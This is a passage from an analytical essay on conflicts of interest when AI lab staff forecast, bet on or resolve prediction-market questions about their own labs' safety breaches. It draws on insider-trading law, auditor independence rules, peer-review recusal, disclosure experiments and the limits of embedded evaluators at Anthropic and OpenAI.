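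A listed lab's lawyers may well ask everyone to hold back more than the rule requires, because a broad instruction is easier to follow. Readers would then lose some informative comments along with the risky ones. But investors can sue a listed company more easily than an unlisted one over misleading statements, including false claims about safety, so the lab's public statements should become somewhat more careful.

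### When a hedge becomes a reason to want a breach

An employee who buys Yes to insure their Lab X shares can easily buy too much. Suppose, as before, that a breach report would reduce the value of the employee's $2 million of shares by 1%, or $20,000, and that Yes costs 20 cents.

| Yes shares bought | Cost | Overall result if the lab reports a breach | Overall result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
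| None | $0 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| 20,000 | $4,000 | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | +$60,000 | −$20,000 |

Without a hedge, the employee would lose $20,000 if a breach were reported. With 20,000 Yes shares, the payout would equal that loss and leave them financially indifferent. With more, the payout would exceed the loss on their equity, giving them a financial reason to want a breach report. A junior employee with $50,000 of equity would lose only $500, so they would pass the point of indifference after spending $100 on Yes shares.

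Insurers limit this danger by requiring customers to have something at stake and by paying no more than the customer loses. Prediction markets have no equivalent limit. Listed companies must disclose their policies on hedging. But company policies against hedging usually target instruments such as options, and an employee might not think of a Yes share as a hedge.

Few people would cause a safety failure for $60,000, and such a large purchase would push up the price in a small market. A more realistic worry is that an employee who should be fixing a problem feels slightly less urgency about it. If the breach has already happened but hasn't been reported, the same bet gives its owner a reason to press for disclosure, which may be good for the public. But any contract that rewards employees for revealing old breaches also rewards them for new ones.

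### Should insiders be allowed to trade anyway?

The law professor Henry Manne gave the classic defence of insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that insiders' trades move prices toward their correct level sooner, that the profits are a good way to reward people who create value, and that most outsiders who trade with insiders would have traded anyway. The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, makes much the same case for insiders' bets as the Adam Smith Institute does.

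Manne's argument about rewards doesn't apply well to safety. An insider can profit from failure as easily as from success, and usually only needs to hear about either one to do so. His claim that insider trading has no real victims resembles the question Van Dyke's lawyer asked about restitution, and it leaves out the effect on people willing to trade with strangers.

A simple model shows that effect. Suppose Lab X has a 20% chance of reporting a breach, and one trader in ten is an insider who knows whether it will. The rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who wants to break even must sell Yes at about 23 cents and buy it at 17, because each customer might know the answer. If half the traders are insiders, the dealer must sell at 43 cents and buy at 8. Outsiders then pay so much to trade that many will leave, and the insiders will have few people to trade with.

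There is some evidence for this from stock markets. Bhattacharya and Daouk, in *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), found that shareholders demanded lower returns after a country's first insider-trading prosecution, but not after it merely passed a law against insider trading. But countries that start prosecuting may be improving other protections at the same time, and raising capital is very different from betting on a breach report.

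Hanson's work also suggests a way around the dealer's problem, which is to have a sponsor pay for the information. He designed an automated dealer whose losses have a fixed limit. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is

> b × ln 2

where b is a number the sponsor chooses, and a larger b means that traders need more money to move the price. With b set at $1,000, the sponsor would lose at most $693. If a foundation knowingly spends that sum to learn what lab staff think, insiders are no longer taking most of their profit from unsuspecting outsiders.

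A sponsor can make insider trading fairer to other traders, but it cannot give an employee permission to use the lab's secrets or stop a hedger from wanting a breach. It also cannot find out what the lab is hiding by asking about the lab's own announcements. Hanson's case is therefore strongest where an outsider decides the outcome, employees cannot influence it, and the lab has agreed in advance that staff may trade in either direction, though few labs would have much reason to agree to that.

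### Play money and unpaid forecasts

An engineer who used the draft report to win play money on Manifold would probably not be committing either kind of fraud. No real payment depends on the event, so the bet is unlikely to be a swap, and play money that nobody can cash out is a weak basis for a wire-fraud charge. The same is true of an unpaid forecast on Metaculus, although the legal position is less clear for a tournament with cash prizes. The engineer could still lose their job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

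However, the leak may be just as bad. If the engineer is well known and raises their public forecast from 10% to 90%, anyone watching can buy Yes on a real-money exchange or sell the lab's shares. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), someone who passes on inside information is generally liable only if they breach a duty for personal benefit, which can include giving the information as a gift to a friend who trades on it. An engineer who posts a forecast publicly and gains nothing would probably escape liability, even if strangers made large profits from it.

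Labs can fill that gap by basing their rules on what a forecast is about, whether or not the forecaster could earn money from it. A ban on all public forecasts about the employer would protect secrets better than a ban on bets, but it would also silence employees who have honest views and no secrets to reveal. A lab could instead let staff give confidential forecasts to an outside researcher, who would publish only a combined figure, and only after the questions resolve.

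## Which auditing rules carry over?

Accountants have spent decades writing rules about biased judgement, a problem that insider-trading law barely covers. Shareholders cannot check a company's books themselves, so an outside auditor does it for them. The rules limit what auditors may own, whom they may work for and how long they may audit the same company.

### Independent in fact and in appearance

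The SEC's Rule 2-01 sets two tests for auditors of companies listed in the US. An auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement (independence in fact), and a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts must agree that the auditor is (independence in appearance). IESBA's international code of ethics for accountants makes the same distinction.

Suppose the engineer at Lab X resolves the question of whether the lab reported a breach of its safety framework. Even if the engineer ruled exactly as a neutral judge would, a trader who lost money on the ruling could not know that, so the engineer would fail the second test.

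IESBA's code also describes a self-review threat, which arises when auditors evaluate work that they or their firm did earlier. An engineer who built the safeguards that failed would face this threat when deciding whether the failure counted as a breach. A resolver who wrote the question would face a milder form of it, because annulling the question means admitting that it was poorly worded.

The more specific rules would affect the Lab X question as follows:

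| Rule for auditors | What it would mean for the Lab X question |
|---|---|
| Nobody who works for the client may audit it | No current employee could resolve it |
| Nobody on the audit team, nor their spouse or dependants, may own a single share in the client | The resolver's household could hold no Lab X shares or options |
| An auditor's fee may not depend on the result | The resolver could not bet on the question |
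| The lead partner must hand over after five years and stay away for five | An outsider could not resolve Lab X questions indefinitely |
| If a client hires someone from the audit team to oversee its financial reporting, the audit firm loses its independence unless a cooling-off period of about a year has passed | A resolver could not go straight into a senior safety job at Lab X |
| A former employee of the client who joins the audit firm must stay off audits of the years they worked there | A former Lab X engineer could rule only on events after they left |

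The ban on employment would be enough to disqualify the engineer. Rotation and cooling-off periods are meant for outsiders, who may grow friendly with a lab's staff or hope to join them. Suppose a resolver thinks that ruling in Lab X's favor would raise their chance of getting a job there that pays $500,000 a year by one percentage point. That increase is worth $5,000 in expected first-year pay, probably far more than anyone would pay them to resolve the question.

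But five years is a long time in AI. An auditor who started when Anthropic first published its framework could stay until 2028 and could already have judged every rewrite. A shorter limit would do more to prevent friendships between auditors and lab staff, but it would also use up the small supply of qualified people faster.

### Internal and external audit

Companies also employ internal auditors, who check their colleagues' work and usually report to the board. These auditors may own shares in the company, and nobody expects investors to rely on them alone, but they still have rules against self-review. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, someone who was responsible for an activity in the past 12 months is presumed unable to assess it objectively.

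Most of the labs' verdicts on their own compliance are internal audits at best. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer both ran the policy and helped decide whether a model satisfied it, which would be hard to reconcile even with the internal auditors' rule.

An employee who gave written evidence to an outside resolver, but had no vote on the ruling, would be doing the work of an internal auditor. External auditors may use internal auditors' findings if they test those findings and take responsibility for the final opinion. Under the same rule, the resolver would have to check a sample of the employee's evidence before ruling.

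### Can an auditor be independent of the client who pays?

None of these rules removes the most obvious conflict, which is that the company being audited pays the auditor. This conflict remains even when a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor and sets the fee, as happens at listed companies in the US.

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that this arrangement makes objective audits psychologically impossible. Accounting involves many judgement calls, and an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a motive to decide the close ones in its favour. If that motive biases auditors without their noticing, as people's roles did in the lawsuit experiments, penalties for dishonesty will not remove the bias.

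In a later article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore added that upsetting a client hurts the auditor immediately, whereas a bad audit harms strangers at some uncertain future date. They proposed fixed-term contracts under which the client could not dismiss the auditor early or rehire them afterwards.

The usual reply is that auditors have far more to lose than one client's fee. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, argued that a large firm risks the income from all its clients on each audit, since the others may leave if it is caught covering for one of them. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), calling a reputation for honesty an accountant's "greatest asset". Investors can also sue the auditor.

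The collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, supports both sides of the argument over whether the risk of ruin deters auditors from protecting a client. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of some $9 billion. Protecting that income was not worth even a 1% chance of destroying the firm. The collapse shows that the risk was real, but it did not deter the people on the Enron account, whose careers depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

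Reputation and liability can still reduce a bias that no individual notices. A firm that fears lawsuits can have a second partner, who is less attached to the client, review each audit. Fees may also matter less than critics expect. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much consulting work auditors sold to struggling clients and whether they warned that those clients might go out of business.

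The word "impossibility" seems too strong for financial audits, but the case against it is weaker for AI safety. Audit failures come to light when a company runs out of money, whereas a lenient ruling on whether Lab X's framework covered some failure might never be exposed. Someone who resolves forecasting questions in their spare time also has no firm to lose and is unlikely to be sued.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

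The best test of changing who pays auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, that covered 473 factories.

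About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate well above the going price.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, and the auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had proved more accurate.

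Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but re-checks showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, and outsiders could look for similar clustering in labs' borderline test results.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In a separate survey at the end, factories in the new system also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. Most of this reduction came from the worst polluters, who presumably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports of extreme pollution.

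Because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system, the system as a whole very probably caused both improvements. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system did more than attract better auditors. But the treated factories got random assignment of auditors, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the study can't separate their effects. The accuracy bonus began a year later, so comparing the two years gives weak evidence of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn how the re-checks worked.

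A forecasting site could easily copy just one part of the system by paying its resolvers from a central fund, but that would achieve little if the re-checks produced most of the effect in Gujarat. To copy the whole system, the site would draw each resolver at random from a pool, pay them a flat fee and have a second person rule again on some questions without seeing the first verdict. If a dishonest ruling earned the resolver $1,000 and the site re-checked one ruling in ten, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed $9,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

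Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two people with the same instrument should get about the same reading. But two honest people could disagree about whether Lab X's framework covered a failure, so a single mismatch would prove little. The Gujarat auditors also seem to have knowingly recorded false numbers, so the experiment does not test whether the same changes would remove the unconscious bias that worried Bazerman and his colleagues.

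### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let embedded evaluators into their labs. These evaluators work for an outside organisation but have access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings.

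| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each Transluce staff member |
| Who pays them | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
| What they see | Much of what an employee sees | Material within an agreed scope; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
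| What the lab can hold back | It can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | It can ask for redactions and for time before publication; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Shares and later jobs | Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity | OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods |

By auditing standards, the worst feature of both arrangements is that the lab picks its own evaluator and can decline to invite them back. The Gujarat package included random assignment of auditors, and neither lab has adopted anything like it. Bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

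The labs have done better on the rules about payment. METR and Transluce depend less on the lab's money than any ordinary auditor does on clients' fees. Apollo Research is closer to the accounting model, since it accepts payment from companies it evaluates. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company withdraw from work on it.

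Two of the other evaluators would have trouble under Rule 2-01. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture, which has partnered with it since December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. The SEC forbids auditors from having most direct business relationships with their clients. At OpenAI, Goodfire's findings are mainly for the company's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work. The piece also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work is probably best treated as internal audit, which may be very useful to OpenAI but is not an independent verdict.

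OpenAI's limits on access drew the most criticism. Sam Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to that. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many test transcripts. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible outsiders in.

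The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because it was unreleased models that alarmed staff at both labs that November. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but a forecaster judging OpenAI's safety record would learn nothing from them.

Apollo's six-person team stays longer, for four months, and works under an unusual restriction. It may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In a financial audit, managers also have to confirm certain facts in writing, and if they refuse, the auditor normally cannot give the company a clean opinion. Apollo has a weaker remedy, which is to tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's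 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. When Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see that the conclusions rested on hidden evidence, though they still could not check it. An accountant's published opinion also rests on private working papers, but US regulators inspect those papers, and nobody outside the labs has a similar power to inspect METR's evidence.

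Labs can also gain from delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it could also push news of a breach past a forecasting question's deadline.

### METR's own conflicts of interest

METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from labs.

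METR depends on AI developers for access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three concern Chinese models that anyone can download. METR sometimes studies released models without the developer's help, but nobody can assess an unreleased model that way.

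For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their best internal models and information about how they used AI. None of the companies could veto the public report, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with them affected the design of the exercise and some judgement calls. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions.

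METR also let any company leave silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left. If companies with bad results were the most likely to leave, the ones in the report would look better than the industry as a whole. By contrast, a listed company that changes auditors must file a public notice and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one.

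Gyges thinks METR would also fail the accountants' test on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Its rules on money are stricter than an auditor's, but the agents in the valuation experiment favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, so refusing payment probably does not remove this kind of bias. METR has still published criticisms of Anthropic, though it might have been harsher without these ties.

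Readers can use METR's disclosures to decide how much to discount its reports. Few labs disclose enough for readers to do the same with the labs' verdicts on themselves. If forecasting adopted the same disclosure rule, whoever resolves a question would publish their shares, past employers and close friends at the lab along with the ruling.

### Missing standards and scarce experts

A financial auditor says whether a company's accounts follow accounting standards that the company did not write. AI safety has no such standards. Each lab writes its own framework, so an auditor could certify that a lab had followed a very weak one. METR recognised this early on. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and METR did not want it called auditing.

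Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with choosing a friendly one. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

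The lack of standards affects some questions much more than others. An outsider with no special training can check whether Lab X published a report on time, or whether it ran a test that its framework names. Auditing rules would carry over to those questions almost unchanged, and there is little reason to let an employee resolve them. It is much harder to judge whether a safeguard was strong enough, and an independent resolver might know too little to do so.

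Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people qualified to judge a lab's safeguards. Suppose there are 200 such people, of whom 150 work at an AI lab and another 30 recently left one or still own shares in one. That leaves 20 people to cover every lab, and some of them will be friends with the staff they are judging.

The accountants' rule on former employees is a reasonable compromise, because it excludes people only from judging the period in which they worked for the client. Joe Benton, for example, could assess what Anthropic did after he left it for METR, as long as he held no Anthropic shares. Now that Anthropic is listed, its former staff should be able to sell their shares much more easily once any lock-up ends, so a ban on holding them would exclude fewer people than it would have a year earlier.

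## Which peer-review rules carry over?

Academic journals, conferences and funders are also short of independent experts, because the people best able to judge a paper on a narrow subject often know its authors, compete with them or hope to work with them. Academics therefore judge each other's work under two main rules. Anyone deciding on a piece of work must withdraw if they have a conflict of interest (recusal), and authors must tell readers about their own conflicts (disclosure).

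### Who has to withdraw

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, builds recusal into its software. Authors and reviewers list their employers and close contacts in an online profile, and the system hides a paper from any reviewer who shares an affiliation with its authors. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, has a longer list of conflicts:

| | NeurIPS | NIH grant review |
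|---|---|---|
| Employer | Any shared affiliation in the past three years, including part-time consulting | Same institution, or same part of it |
| Collaborators | Co-authors of original research in the past three years | Professional relationships in the past three years |
| Adviser and student | No time limit | Past ten years |
| Money | Not among the listed conflicts | More than $10,000 in shares, fees and similar benefits |
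| Job-hunting | Not among the listed conflicts | A recent interview at the applicant's institution |

Both the NeurIPS and NIH rules would stop an engineer at Lab X from resolving the breach question. They differ on a former employee who left four years ago and kept $2 million of shares. Under the NeurIPS rules, that person could judge the lab unless they chose to declare a conflict. NIH's limit would exclude them, because the US regulation published on govinfo counts the current value of shares a reviewer owns.

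Neither list clearly excludes employees of rival labs. An engineer at Lab Y doesn't work for Lab X, and NIH doesn't treat working in the same field as a conflict. NIH is stricter when reviewing contracts, where bidders compete for the same money, and keeps a reviewer with any conflict out of the whole meeting. A forecasting site could use this stricter rule for questions that compare labs, such as which one will report a breach first, and exclude staff from every lab being compared.

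An NIH official decides how to handle each conflict, but an employee who creates a Manifold market about their own lab decides alone how to handle their own. A fixed rule about employers also protects secrets, as a permanent restricted list does for bets.

NeurIPS lets reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and it warns that a few have bid deceptively. A site that asked for volunteers to resolve the Lab X question would run a similar risk, because people with a stake in the answer have the most reason to volunteer. Assigning resolvers at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, avoids this.

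### Resolvers as reviewers, forecasters as authors

An employee who decides how a forecasting question about their own lab resolves is acting as a reviewer, so the recusal rule carries over. Forecasters and commentators are more like authors, so disclosure suits them better. Medical journals publish trials by drug companies' own scientists, provided the paper discloses who employs them. If a forecasting site barred everyone with a conflict from forecasting, it would lose the useful information that insiders have.

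Many journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, reviewers must tell the editor about anything that could bias them and withdraw if the potential for bias exists. They also may not use unpublished work to further their own interests, a rule that would stop a resolver from betting on a ruling they were about to make. Editors with conflicts of interest must withdraw too, and editors should regularly publish their own interests. On a forecasting site, the rules for editors would apply to the administrators.

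Sumbly's *ICMJE Disclosure Form* (2022), a standard author form completed for a paper on leukaemia, has 13 items, including grants, consulting fees, patents, and stock or options. Most items cover the past 36 months. Authors who are unsure whether to list something should list it. The form has no separate line for employment, which readers can normally see from an author's affiliation but often can't see from a Metaculus forecast or a social media post.

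NeurIPS also hides authors' names from reviewers. A forecasting site could similarly give a panel the facts of an incident and the relevant clause of the framework, with the lab's name removed, and ask whether the clause covers the incident. Panellists who followed the news would often recognise the lab, just as NeurIPS reviewers sometimes come across a paper's public draft. Removing the name might still help with obscure failures, where it would otherwise influence the verdict most.

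### Jars of coins

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, since it takes one sentence and excludes nobody. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who receive advice. Cain's doctoral thesis describes the full design. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw the suggestions, looked at each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for estimates closer to the true value.

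Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to a limit, and for half of them a note under their advice disclosed this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
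| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled how much advisers exaggerated. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning made biased advice acceptable.

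The results for estimators are less clear than those for advisers. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were more scattered. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The increase in error was statistically significant, but the fall in earnings narrowly missed significance. In a market that combines many people's views, the average guess matters more than the scatter, so the harm could be smaller there.

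A follow-up with 261 people and real house prices dealt with some of these problems. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed their conflict.

The same thing could happen with the Lab X question. Suppose a neutral expert and a reader who hasn't yet heard from the engineer would both say 20%. Without disclosure, the engineer says 15%, the reader gives that forecast half the weight, and the reader's estimate falls to 17.5%. With disclosure, the engineer says 5% and the reader cuts the weight to a third. The reader trusts the engineer less but ends up at 15%, further from the expert.

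### Conflicts that people can give up

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which the advisers with the coins could not do. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. Disclosure again made advice more biased, with estimates averaging 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without.

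In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. When their choice stayed private, 63% chose the payment that created a conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The average bias in the advice fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of correct guesses rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was optional. Optional disclosure worked partly because recipients learned if an adviser had declined to disclose.

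A lab employee can't leave their employer without losing most of the inside knowledge that makes them useful. Disclosing that tie therefore resembles the situation in the first experiment, and might make the employee feel freer to be biased. But an employee can easily avoid betting on a question they comment on, or offering to resolve it. They can also sell their shares once the lab is publicly traded and any lock-up period has ended. Disclosure would probably do the most good by making people drop these avoidable interests.

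Evidence from medicine suggests that people give up small interests more readily than large ones. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study of US states that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. If labs are similar, a disclosure rule might persuade an engineer to drop a $50 bet while an officer with millions in shares kept them.

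### Do readers use disclosures?

Peer reviewers seem to ignore disclosed conflicts of interest. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which only some reviewers saw the authors' conflicts. Disclosure had no detectable effect on any of the quality ratings, although the reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. The trial covered nearly 1,500 papers, so it would probably have detected a large effect. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) attributes the result to a lack of guidance on how to use the information. The reviewers may also have been right to judge the papers by their methods alone, but readers can't judge a one-line forecast that way because it doesn't describe its methods.

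Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between two dice, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the other person picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people complied if the adviser's interest was secret and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt.

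This pressure was weaker when people chose in private or had time to think. Someone reading an employee's comment on a forecasting site has both privacy and time to think, so the pressure should matter little there. It could matter more for a journalist on the phone to a lab's head of policy, or for panellists who must vote in front of the employee advising them.

A disclosure can also raise trust by signaling expertise, as Sah's review *The paradox of disclosure* describes. This seems the greater danger with lab staff, because "I work at Lab X" is a credential as well as a warning. A reader who sees that line under an engineer's 5% forecast may well conclude that the engineer has checked.

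Cain and Banker (2020) note that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosing a conflict of interest works. They argue that disclosure tends to succeed when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An AI lab employee who sincerely trusts their lab too much gives readers no such clue.

One remedy is to show people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they could compare the two, but only when the bias was clear and they saw both at once. A forecasting site could do this by showing the median forecast of Lab X's staff next to everyone else's. Seeing that staff forecast 8% and outsiders 20%, for example, would be more useful to readers than a general warning about bias. If only two or three staff forecast, however, the separate figure could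 reveal what one of them knew.

### When a company pays for the research

Medicine also has the best evidence on whether company funding is associated with favourable findings. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too uncertain to show a difference.

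These figures can't prove that money changed the results, because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which a better product wouldn't explain. Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and did better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues inferred a bias that these checks miss. A company could create such a bias by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by leaving bad results unpublished.

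Labs likewise choose which safety tests to run and which results to release. Requiring them to name a test's funder would not reveal the tests they never ran. The size of the effect may also differ for labs, because a drug trial usually tests whether one product works, whereas a lab may want a test to show both that its model is capable and that it isn't dangerous.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The first version of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch revised the paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

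OpenAI's undisclosed ties to FrontierMath went well beyond funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and most of their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

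This mattered to anyone who took o3's score as an independent result, to rival labs that had no such access, and to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI had exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI may have used more computing power in December, and both the model and the set of problems had changed. Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems to check whether OpenAI's models did worse on them, but that check can detect only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250 could differ by 13 percentage points by chance.

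Epoch published the terms of the deal and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access at the outset. NeurIPS would have required the paper to name OpenAI as a funder, but only in the final version, long after the mathematicians had done their work. ICMJE's rules are more relevant because they require authors to explain the sponsor's role and their own access to the data, and discourage contracts that interfere with publication. ICMJE (2026) added that research agreements should expressly provide for authors' access to the data. None of these rules requires disclosure of what the sponsor can see, which readers of the o3 score most needed to know.

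### A small field with many friendships

Recusal for personal ties could remove most of the experts left after recusal for employment. Suppose 20 qualified people have no job or shares at any lab, and each has a 5% chance of having recently written a paper with any given member of Lab X's safety team. If the team has ten members, about 12 of the 20 experts have no such tie (20 × 0.95¹⁰). If it has 50, only one or two have no tie. Real co-authors cluster in groups, so more experts would probably remain eligible, but a strict rule could still leave the site with nobody to ask.

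Funders and conferences narrow their conflict rules in several ways. NIH does not count coauthorship of papers with very many authors as a conflict. Such papers are common in AI, but NeurIPS lists no similar exception. ICML, another machine-learning conference, asks people to declare a conflict with a whole institution only when it is genuine, and usually to treat an internship as a conflict with particular colleagues. The US regulation on govinfo requires recusal for even the appearance of a conflict, but NIH's director can waive this if the review would otherwise be impractical and its integrity would not suffer.

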